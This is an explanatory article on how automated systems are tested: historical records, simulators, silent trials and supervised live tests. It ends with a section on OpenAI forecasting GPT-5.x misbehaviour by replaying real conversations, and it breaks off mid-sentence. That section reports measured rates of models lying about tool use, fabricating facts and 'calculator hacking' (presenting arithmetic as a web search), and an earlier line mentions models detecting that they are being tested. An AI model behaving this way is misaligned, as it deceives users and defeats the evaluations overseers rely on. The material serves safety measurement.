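# Testing automated systems under live human supervision, on historical data and in controlled environments

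## Four kinds of test and the decision they inform

Automated systems increasingly make decisions that trained people used to make, such as which emergency patient a doctor sees first, when a car brakes and how a shop answers a complaint. A new system usually works beside a person who can overrule it. Its developer, its buyer or a regulator must eventually decide whether the system can work without that person, and they base the decision largely on tests. Some tests require little more than running a program over last year's files. Others put the system on a public road with a trained driver at the wheel. These tests let an evaluator observe different things, and people can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

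### What the decision needs

Such a decision usually rests on the claim that, without a supervisor and in stated operating conditions, the system causes harm no more often than an agreed limit. A supervisor is someone who watches the system at work and has the authority and means to step in. The operating conditions are the places, users, tasks and circumstances for which someone wants approval. For a car, the claim might be that it has at most one injury crash in a given number of million kilometres on the mapped streets of one city, in dry weather, with nobody ready to take the controls.

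Regulators ask for something close to this. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show through simulation, track testing and real-world trials that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The comparison with a human gives the limit a reference point, but someone still has to work out how often a competent driver causes harm on the same roads.

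Severity matters as well as frequency. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A needless hour in a waiting room and a missed heart attack therefore need separate limits. The Act also counts "the specific context and conditions of use", the legal counterpart of operating conditions, as part of a system's intended purpose.

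The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver in the vehicle, and then without a driver, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Mileage measures how much testing took place but sets no limit on harm, so the judgment of safety depends mainly on the safety case, which the rules also require. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

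### The four tests

A *historical-data evaluation* runs the system on records of past events and compares its outputs with what people recorded at the time. Most development starts with this kind of test because the data already exist and nobody can be harmed.

A *controlled test* takes place in conditions that the evaluator sets: a simulator, a closed track, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) or a consultation staged with actors. The evaluator can repeat the test and include dangerous situations. Simon Burton, a vehicle safety engineer at Bosch, argues in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that simulation and component tests suit rare cases and situations too dangerous to re-enact on a road. Real-world tests are more likely to expose common problems and those that appear only when all the components work together. He also thinks controlled methods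 are better at checking a system's reaction to known hazards than its resilience to unknown ones. A further complication with language models is that they may detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

A *silent trial* runs the system on live inputs but withholds its outputs from the people making the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes it for hospitals as putting an AI system into the operational systems it is meant for, without affecting patient care. The paper calls for the trial to assess more than accuracy. A hospital can also use it to find out whether the system fits its workflow and to choose the score above which a patient counts as high-risk.

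In a *live supervised test*, the system acts in the real setting while a person watches and can stop or override it. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that stops, corrects or replaces the system's action. In driving, this is usually called a disengagement.

All four differ from *unsupervised operation*, in which the system acts without anyone watching who could stop each harmful action in time. California's driverless phase is officially testing, and the state sets standards for remote drivers and assistants, but a car is operating unsupervised if its remote assistant cannot stop it before it hits something. Similarly, a hospital that reviews its software's decisions every Friday is auditing the software rather than supervising it, because the review happens after the software has acted.

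### One system through all four

A hypothetical triage assistant reads the symptoms, pulse and blood pressure of each patient who arrives at an emergency department and assigns an urgency level, which determines the order in which doctors see patients.

- **Historical-data evaluation.** Run on last year's records, the assistant might rate as minor a number of patients who ended up in intensive care, which is well worth knowing. The records cannot show how a patient whom the nurse rushed through would have fared in the waiting room.
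- **Controlled test.** Evaluators can present the same stroke fifty times, with slurred answers or a missing blood pressure reading, and see when the assistant fails. They will meet only the difficulties they thought of.
- **Silent trial.** For three months the assistant rates every arrival while the nurses, who never see its ratings, triage as usual. The hospital learns whether it copes with this winter's patients and with half-completed forms, and nothing about what its ratings would do to anyone.
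- **Live supervised test.** The ratings now set the queue, and a nurse can move a patient up. The hospital sees real waits under the assistant's own ordering, but whenever the nurse steps in it loses sight of what the assistant's choice would have led to.

| | Are the inputs real and current? | Do the system's actions change what happens next? | Can a person prevent harm? | Is the outcome of the system's own action observed? |
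|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical-data evaluation | Real, not current | No | No need: nobody acts on the outputs | No, except where the recorded action was the same |
| Controlled test | Usually not; the evaluator makes or selects them | Yes in a simulator or on a track; often not in a benchmark | Yes: the evaluator controls the setting | Yes where the system acts, but only inside the test setting |
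| Silent trial | Yes | No | No need: the outputs reach nobody who decides | No, except where the people in charge did the same |
| Live supervised test | Yes | Yes, until the supervisor intervenes | Yes, if the supervisor notices in time | Only where the supervisor lets the action stand |
| Unsupervised operation | Yes | Yes | Not reliably in time | Yes, if someone follows it up |

A silent trial takes place on the ward with current patients, but most of its answers in this table match those for a study of old files. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a paper on decision tools in clinics, distinguishes bench studies from situated ones by whether people have to respond to the tool. By that standard, a silent trial is a bench study.

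Medical practice tends to follow the table's order roughly and stop before its last row. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for software that helps to choose a heart-rhythm drug. Developers build and check the model on past records, check it on data from other places and periods, and then run it silently. The next stages are early studies of its clinical effect and of how people use it, a randomised trial, and surveillance after deployment. The trial compares AI-assisted prescribing with conventional prescribing, so a doctor is still involved. A good result would support a claim about the doctor and software together, but removing the doctor would require evidence for a different claim.

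### Open and closed loops

The table's second question is whether the system's outputs change what happens next. Engineers call a test *closed-loop* if they do and *open-loop* if they don't. Testing a steering model on video of a human's drive is open-loop. Whatever steering angle the model proposes, the next frame shows the road as the human driver's steering left it, so the test never shows how the model would handle the results of its own mistakes.

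*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. The study tested three publicly available models that compute a steering angle from a front-camera image, running each through 90 simulated scenarios in both kinds of test. In the open-loop test, the model saw a prepared sequence of images and passed if its average error stayed under 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The results disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three models. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the model passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test.

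Some of that gap may come from the different measures, since one bad bend can have little effect on an average error but still take the car past a limit on straying from the lane. The measures cannot explain all of it. In one scenario the model's error stayed below one degree, yet the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre because small errors in the same direction added up. Both versions used simulated images, so unrealistic images cannot explain the difference either.

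Historical-data evaluations and silent trials are open-loop, meaning the system's outputs don't affect its later inputs. The triage assistant could build up errors in much the same way as the steering models. If it wrongly rates a patient as urgent, everyone behind that patient waits longer for a doctor, and some get worse while waiting. Replaying old records can't reproduce this effect because the assistant's ratings don't change the recorded queue.

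### Distribution shift, and what an AUROC measures

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it handles in use. For example, the patients may be older, the scanner may be new, or the forms may have been redesigned.

Evaluators of medical software often see it as a fall in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who turned out to have the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

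*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 before the silent trial and 0.50 during it, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages had shifted, the balance of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images were in a different format. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. The original 0.90 may have been accurate for the infants and images used in the earlier test.

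Live data help here because they reflect the case mix, imaging variation and workflow of the place where the system will work, which older data may miss, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out. But they are still a sample from one place over a few months.

Even a stable AUROC is not enough to support the deployment claim, because it measures only how well the scores rank patients. If every patient's score rose by ten points, the AUROC would stay the same, but more patients would cross the fixed threshold for urgent cases. To estimate a rate of harm, an evaluator also needs to know where that threshold is, how many patients fall on the wrong side of it, and what happens to them.

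### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the system or the supervisor acted differently. Not every test depends on one. A model's prediction does not change whether an infant's kidney is blocked, so a doctor can find out and mark the prediction right or wrong. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a check at the children's hospital GOSH. For 1,052 admissions over six months, the hospital stored a model's predictions of length of stay where clinicians could not see them, and the researchers then compared them with the children's actual stays.

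Advice about what to do is harder to score. Suppose the triage assistant would have sent a woman to the waiting room, but the nurse took her straight to a doctor and she recovered. Her recovery is evidence about the nurse's decision, but it doesn't show whether she would have recovered after a two-hour wait. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on clinical AI, argues that developers should judge their systems as they would a treatment, by the effect on patients' outcomes. For work with past records, it recommends causal off-policy evaluation, a group of statistical methods that use decisions made one way to estimate what would have happened if they had been made another way.

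A live supervised test still leaves a gap in the evidence, but in different cases. The hospital sees what follows from the assistant's rating only when the nurse lets it stand. When she overrules it, the hospital can't observe what the assistant's rating would have led to, and those are the patients for whom her absence would have mattered most.

### Names that change between fields

Terminology varies across the literature, most of all for "online testing". Ul Haq and colleagues use it for closed-loop testing, which they say mostly happens in simulators because testing on real roads is expensive and dangerous. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, use it for testing after deployment, for instance by splitting customers between an old model and a new one. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, allow "a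 real or virtual application environment" in one passage but describe online testing as live and in production in another. A developer who says a system passed online testing may therefore mean a simulator run or an experiment on paying customers. "Closed-loop" is a safer term for tests with feedback, and adding "controlled" or "live supervised" shows where the test took place.

The term "shadow mode" causes less trouble. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* uses it for a period in which no radiologist or clinician could see the software's outputs, which is a silent trial. McCradden and colleagues list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for this, and the team at GOSH wrote "silent deployment". Practice varies more than the definitions do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review,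 found that the method differs from study to study and has no standard form. The name fits only as long as nobody who makes the decisions can see the outputs, so a trial is no longer silent if a doctor can open them on a second screen.

"Pilot" is an even looser term. *Prospective Human Validation of Artificial Intelligence Interventions in Cardiology* applies it to "implementations or preliminary investigations" that assess impact, feasibility, cost and risk, which could include a silent trial, a live supervised test or a small unsupervised launch. The AI Act's definition of "testing in real-world conditions" is similarly broad. It covers temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation and does not specify whether anyone acts on the outputs. A study under either name counts as a silent trial if no decision-maker sees the outputs, as a live supervised test if the system acts and a person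 can stop it in time, and as unsupervised operation if the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

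## Testing on historical records

To test the triage assistant on last year's patients, a hospital first sets some records aside so nobody uses them to build or tune the system. It then gives the assistant each record as it stood when the patient arrived, without the later entries, and compares the output with either the urgency level the nurse chose or what later happened to the patient. If the hospital scores the assistant against the nurses' choices, the test can't show that the assistant is better than they are, because every case where the assistant is right and the nurse was wrong counts as an error.

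Besides being harmless, the method is fast and easy to repeat. A hospital can run a hundred thousand records overnight, repeat the run after every change to the software and compare two versions on the same patients. Other researchers can repeat the test if they have the data. These advantages have made it the usual method in research on recommender systems, the software that picks songs or products for a user. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published studies relied on it.

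Historical records are most useful when the evaluator only wants to know what a new version would do. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, by Schultzberg and Ottens of Spotify (2024), recommends running real past queries through a new version of a search system and counting how many results change, by how much and for which queries. If a change meant for long queries mostly alters the results of short ones, developers can drop it before any listener sees it. This test requires an accurate reconstruction of what each version would return, but no theory of how listeners would react. It is harder to use historical records to work out what would have happened after listeners saw the new results.

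### Actions that nobody took

Listeners can't click on a song that the old version of a system never showed them. As Schultzberg and Ottens point out, past clicks can therefore be used to evaluate a new version only where its results overlap with the old one's. The method gets weaker the more the new version differs from the old one, because fewer of its results have recorded clicks.

*SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a machine stops responding, Azure can wait between one and ten minutes for it to recover before rebooting it. If Azure never waits longer than three minutes, its records don't show what a four-minute wait would achieve. But after a ten-minute wait, the engineers also know what would have happened if Azure had waited only two minutes, or five. Most decisions, including those in triage, reveal less about the alternatives.

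The team could measure the error because Azure had once spent two months always waiting the full ten minutes, which revealed the true cost of any shorter wait. They cut these data down to what a later policy with shorter waits would have recorded, then used both versions to estimate the cost of a new policy. The full data gave the correct cost, but the reduced data gave an estimate that was 9% too high. Adding more of the reduced data made the estimate more precise but did not correct the error.

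### Importance weighting

If the old policy took an action at least some of the time, an evaluator can make the few cases where it did stand in for the rest. A policy here is any rule for choosing an action, whether a person or a program applies it. The basic tool of off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's records to judge another, is the importance-weighting estimator, also known as inverse propensity scoring:

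$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\;y_i$$

In case *i*, the old policy received the information *x* and took the action *a*, and the outcome was *y*. The fraction is the weight, which is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's.

Suppose the old policy randomly assigned action A to 90% of 1,000 cases and action B to the other 10%, and the new policy always chooses B. The 900 A cases each get a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, so they don't affect the estimate. The 100 B cases each get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If 30 of them ended badly, the estimated rate of bad outcomes under the new policy is 30 × 10 / 1,000, or 30%. The weighting works because each B case represents ten similar cases, nine of which happened to get A.

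The estimate is right on average but imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%, whereas 1,000 real cases of B would have given an interval of 27% to 33%. The estimate is much less reliable for rare harms. If B seriously harms one person in 1,000, the 100 usable cases will contain no such harm about nine times in ten, and the estimate will be zero. If they contain one, the estimate will be 1%, which is ten times too high.

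Even fewer records match when each case involves a sequence of decisions. If a case involves five choices in a row and the new policy picks B every time, the probability that the old policy did the same is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. An evaluator would need ten million records to expect 100 matches. This example is extreme, since most new policies resemble the old one. If the old policy had a 90% chance of making the new policy's choice at each step, about 590 of every 1,000 records would match on all five. Evaluators can therefore use this method to test a modest revision of a system that acts many times in a row, but can hardly use it to test a radical replacement.

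The arithmetic also assumes that the old policy chose at random with known probabilities, which nurses don't do. A nurse may send a patient straight through because he looks grey, without recording that reason. The patients she rushed are then sicker than their records suggest, so weights calculated from the records will be misleading. Lécuyer and colleagues avoid this by having the system choose some actions at random and log the probability of each. Azure was already waiting the full ten minutes in 35% of cases to collect data of this kind. A cloud company can accept a few minutes of downtime to do this, but a hospital cannot send patients with suspected strokes to the waiting room at random.

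They also assume that one decision does not affect the consequences of later ones. This is reasonable for separate machines but not for the triage queue, where moving one patient forward makes someone else wait.

*Doubly robust estimators*, the best-known refinement, combine the weights with a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each action. In the example above, suppose the model predicts that 25% of all 1,000 cases would end badly under B. It would then predict 25 bad outcomes among the 100 real B cases, but 30 occurred. The estimator multiplies the five extra bad outcomes by the weight of ten to get 50 per 1,000, or five percentage points, and adds this to the model's 25%. The result is again 30%, but a model that predicts individual cases well will make the estimate less erratic, because the large weights multiply only the model's errors.

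The name refers to a guarantee that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. The guarantee doesn't hold if both are wrong, and an unrecorded factor like the grey face can make both wrong at once. The refinement also doesn't help where the old policy never chose B, because the estimate is then just the model's prediction, with no real B cases to correct it.

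### Selective labels

Bail records lack some defendants' outcomes and omit reasons for judges' decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The people whose outcomes are on file are therefore not a random sample, because earlier human decisions selected them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

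Historical records can be used to test software in only some of the cases where it disagrees with a person, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on his work for a small-loans company. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. It couldn't do this when the software would have approved a loan that an officer refused, because no loan was made. A lender can therefore use its records to test whether software would avoid its past bad loans, but not whether the software would find good borrowers among the people the lender turned away, which may be the main reason for buying it.

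One repair, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and that cases are assigned to them at random, so both see similar people. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 releases and uses the algorithm to choose ten of them to hold. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so the evaluator can compare their failure rate with that of the strict judge's 80. This works without a record of either judge's reasons. But the algorithm chooses only among people the lenient judge released, so the comparison cannot show whether it would have been right to release any of the ten defendants that judge held.

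Another approach is to calculate how much missing outcomes could affect the results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. The judge always made the decision, so the researchers had to work out from the records how the score would have performed alone.

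Judges decided 943 cases without seeing the recommendation. In 195 of them, the score favoured cash bail but the judge released the person without a deposit, so the court could later see how that person behaved. In another 89 cases, or 9.4%, the judge demanded cash bail where the score did not favour it. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved if released without a deposit. If all of them would have caused trouble, the judge was right and the score wrong in all 89 cases, and the reverse is true if none would have. On these cases alone, the difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide. D'Amour's version of the formula gives the same width when both kinds of error count equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining the cases in which judges saw the recommendation with those in which they did not.

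Even with that uncertainty, the researchers could conclude that the score on its own did significantly worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who would have caused no trouble. The score's harshness probably helped the researchers, because most of its disagreements with the judges were in cases with a recorded outcome. With a more lenient algorithm, more of the disagreements would have had unknown outcomes. The method also assumes that a recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, say, a defendant behaved differently after hearing the judge read the score aloud.

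*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels, even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that experts can be consistent. If every loan officer refuses every applicant of a certain kind, there are no accepted applicants of that kind to weight more heavily. The paper proposes filling in some missing outcomes from the experts' own consistent judgements. This is sensible where the experts are right, but it leaves the evaluator no way to discover that they are all wrong.

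### Driving scores that reward imitation

A driving system that beats another at matching recorded drives can do worse than it when each system drives for itself. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested several planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. They ran 1,118 short scenarios in open loop and in closed loop on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's proposed path, up to eight seconds ahead, follows the one the human took. The closed-loop score measures whether the planner, when it drives, avoids causing a collision, stays on the road and makes progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

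| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replay their recorded paths | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (hand-written rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules, choosing among simulated options) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned long-range predictions) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
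| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open got the best open-loop score of any planner although it receives no information about other road users. Its only inputs are the car's recent motion and the centre of the lane it should follow, which are enough to predict roughly where a human driver will be a few seconds later. In one scenario it proposed a path along the human's lane and scored well, but when it controlled the car, its small errors built up and the car left the road. IDM took a different lane from the human's and drove along it safely, but scored badly in open loop because its path differed from the human's.

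The hybrid planner's result casts more doubt on the open-loop score. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of a planned path for steering, and the hybrid changes PDM-Closed's path only after that. The change doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but left the closed-loop scores unchanged.

The closed-loop figures also have weaknesses. PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula much like the one the benchmark uses for scoring. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which also found that learned planners did well in open loop and struggled in closed loop, warns that the reacting cars follow rules similar to IDM's and may give IDM an unfair advantage. That advantage looks small here, since IDM scored almost the same when the other cars replayed their recorded paths. But *NuPlan* (2021), an early description of the benchmark, acknowledges that replayed cars may run straight into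 a test car that is no longer where the human's car was. All the planners also had perfect information about their surroundings.

The table is good evidence that closeness to a human's path is a poor measure of driving. We can't infer much from it about how any of these planners would do on a road, and learned planners may have improved since. The same problem affects anyone who replays old chat logs through a new language model, because each user message after the first was a response to the old model.

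### Backtests and hindsight

A *backtest* calculates what a trading strategy would have earned at past prices. Finance should suit testing on historical data unusually well, because prices are recorded whether or not anyone traded, so there are no selective labels, and a small investor's orders barely move the market. If backtests still fail to predict later returns, the cause must be something other than selective labels or the effect of the investor's own orders.

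*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading strategies, which test them on historical data, with the strategies' later performance. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, individual backtest measures explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance, and the correlation for annual returns was negative. However, luck has a large influence on returns over a period as short as nine months, so even an excellent backtest would have predicted them poorly.

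A study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted found a median deterioration of 73% between the backtest and the live period (reported in Alpha Architect, 2018). This result is harder to explain by luck alone, because luck in the live period should have helped about as many strategies as it hurt. Worse markets may account for some of the fall, but the banks also had a strong reason to pick the strategies whose backtests looked best.

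Testing many trading strategies on historical data and keeping the best can make a worthless strategy look good. Suppose a worthless strategy has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a backtest by luck. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated worthless strategies has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and with 100 the chance is over 99%. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that the more configurations someone tries, the more likely the best backtest is to be overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the past that won't recur. The paper adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried, so an investor cannot tell how much to discount the result.

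A hospital that compares 200 versions of its triage assistant on one set of held-out records is likely to overestimate how well the best-scoring version will perform. None of the versions trained on those records, but the developers used them to choose the winner. The usual remedy is to set aside a separate set of records and use it only once, to test the chosen version.

Withholding test records from developers doesn't remove what they already know. The Economist (2015) gives the example of a researcher who designs a strategy to avoid bank shares in 2007 and 2008. Even if she holds those years out of the data, she still knows about the financial crisis. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher cited in the article, thinks the only true test is to see whether a strategy works in the future, which few investors have the patience for.

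Information from the future can also get into the records. Suppose the triage file has a field for the ward each patient went to, which staff fill in hours after triage. An assistant that relies on this field will score well on old records but do worse with live patients, for whom the field is still blank. Splitting the data carelessly has a similar effect. If a shop divides its sales records at random into training and test sets, a recommender may train on what a customer bought on Friday and then be tested on what she bought the Tuesday before. A language model's training text may also describe the event that an evaluator asks it to forecast.

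The remedy is to split the records by date and rebuild each one as it stood when the decision was made. Published papers often don't make clear whether the researchers did this. Mancino and colleagues examined 517 papers on recommender systems and found that similar descriptions of how data was split can refer to different procedures. Even with a clean split by date, next year's cases may not resemble last year's, as happened with the kidney model, whose performance fell to chance on live data.

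### Checks on a historical estimate

A few easy checks can show that an estimate is unreliable, though passing them does not prove it sound. Schultzberg and Ottens suggest starting with the system already in use. The evaluator reruns that system on its past inputs in the test set-up and compares the results with what it returned at the time. If they differ much, the set-up is faulty and its results for a new version mean little.

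For a weighted estimate, the evaluator should check the weights before looking at the estimate. The weights should average about 1. They do in the example with 1,000 cases, because 100 cases have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0. If there had been only 60 B cases, the average would have been 0.6. That is far lower than chance would plausibly produce, so the logged probabilities would almost certainly be wrong. A few huge weights are another bad sign. The *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, shows how much they matter. It is 100 in the example, but if one record had a weight of 500 and 500 others had a weight of 1, it would be about four, even though the weights would still add up to 1,000.

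An organisation that has changed its policy before can also use records from before the change to predict its effect, then compare the prediction with what happened. This tests the probabilities, the model and the assumptions together. Where outcomes are missing, the evaluator can fill them in twice, first with the values least favourable to the new system and then with the most favourable. If the new system beats the old one only in the second version, the records aren't enough to show which system is better.

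Because so many conditions have to hold, Schultzberg and Ottens recommend using historical tests of user benefit mainly to reject bad versions, and using live experiments to identify good ones. This advice holds only if every good version would pass the historical test. A triage assistant that rates recorded heart attacks as minor deserves rejection on that evidence alone. But a team that screened planners by their open-loop score would have rejected PDM-Closed, which scored 42, and kept PDM-Open.

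## Replaying real conversations to forecast a language model's behaviour

A company that replaces its language model every few months can use old records to forecast how the new version will behave, then check the forecast by counting how often each behaviour occurs after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with the GPT-5 series of "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

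Developers mostly test new models on prompts that they wrote as tests or chose because earlier models handled them badly. A model that misbehaves on 5% of such prompts might misbehave once in 1,000 ordinary conversations or once in a million. OpenAI wanted to estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary conversations before releasing it.

Chat logs are better than bail records for testing a new system on historical data. The new model writes its own reply to each old request, and a grader can judge that reply directly, so nobody has to guess how an untried action would have turned out. This works only for misbehaviour that appears in the conversation, because the logs don't show what a user would have done with bad advice.

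### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a lease and then asked it to look up the current limit on rent increases. The researchers keep the conversation through the second request and delete GPT-5.2's reply to it, along with everything after. GPT-5.4, the candidate for release, then writes a new reply. The researchers do the same for a large random sample of requests from recent conversations.

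An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another language model, the grader, then follows written instructions to check each reply against the full list. If it flags 20 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast for hate is 20 per 100,000. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions before the release, then run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real replies afterwards.

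Eleven of the list's 20 categories concern harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as helping with a violent crime or reinforcing someone's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

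The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results, so they could not fit the forecasts to the results. But the April forecasts, which are the ones they mainly report, came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

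### How well the forecasts did

The study compared the replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine of the categories. Over three changes of model, the live rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

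Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model in the study gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the scores tied and did not predict a rise or a fall. The ties still count as misses because extremist replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without these three cases, though, replay's lead would be much smaller, at nine correct out of ten against seven for the Challenging Prompts.

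The 92% figure also excludes categories that changed little, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. When Williams and colleagues counted all 27 cases, the replays gave correct forecasts in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

A developer may also want to know how high the new rate will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line.

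Much of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and live rates. GPT-5.2's live rates, which OpenAI had without replaying any conversations, correlate with GPT-5.4's live rates almost as well, at about 0.87.

The most demanding comparison was therefore with the assumption that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count:

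$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of replies the grader flagged out of *N*. Lower scores are better. The replays scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The table gives some of the underlying rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
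|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been very useful before release, because that behaviour tripled. But the forecast for fabricated facts was so far off that it alone put the replays behind on average. They would have been much further behind without the category for lying about tools. Because the average depends so heavily on single categories, it can't show which method is better.

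The replays also gave better estimates than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The Challenging Prompts estimates were a weak baseline, because the researchers fitted a line to only three earlier models for each category. The strength of the evidence also depended on the version of the analysis. With the forecasts from before the release, the p-value (the chance of a lead at least this large if neither method were better) was 0.13. It fell to 0.006 with the April forecasts, then rose to 0.047 when the researchers corrected a mistake that had put the Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage.

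The forecast was least accurate for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would become less common, but its rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast rate.

Calculator hacking was also the audit's one success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies showed that OpenAI could have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.1 did it often, which made it fairly easy to catch.

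### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. It can also go wrong because the replay software doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations as well as on openings from GPT-5.2's. If *r*(5.4→5.2) is the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's users, then:

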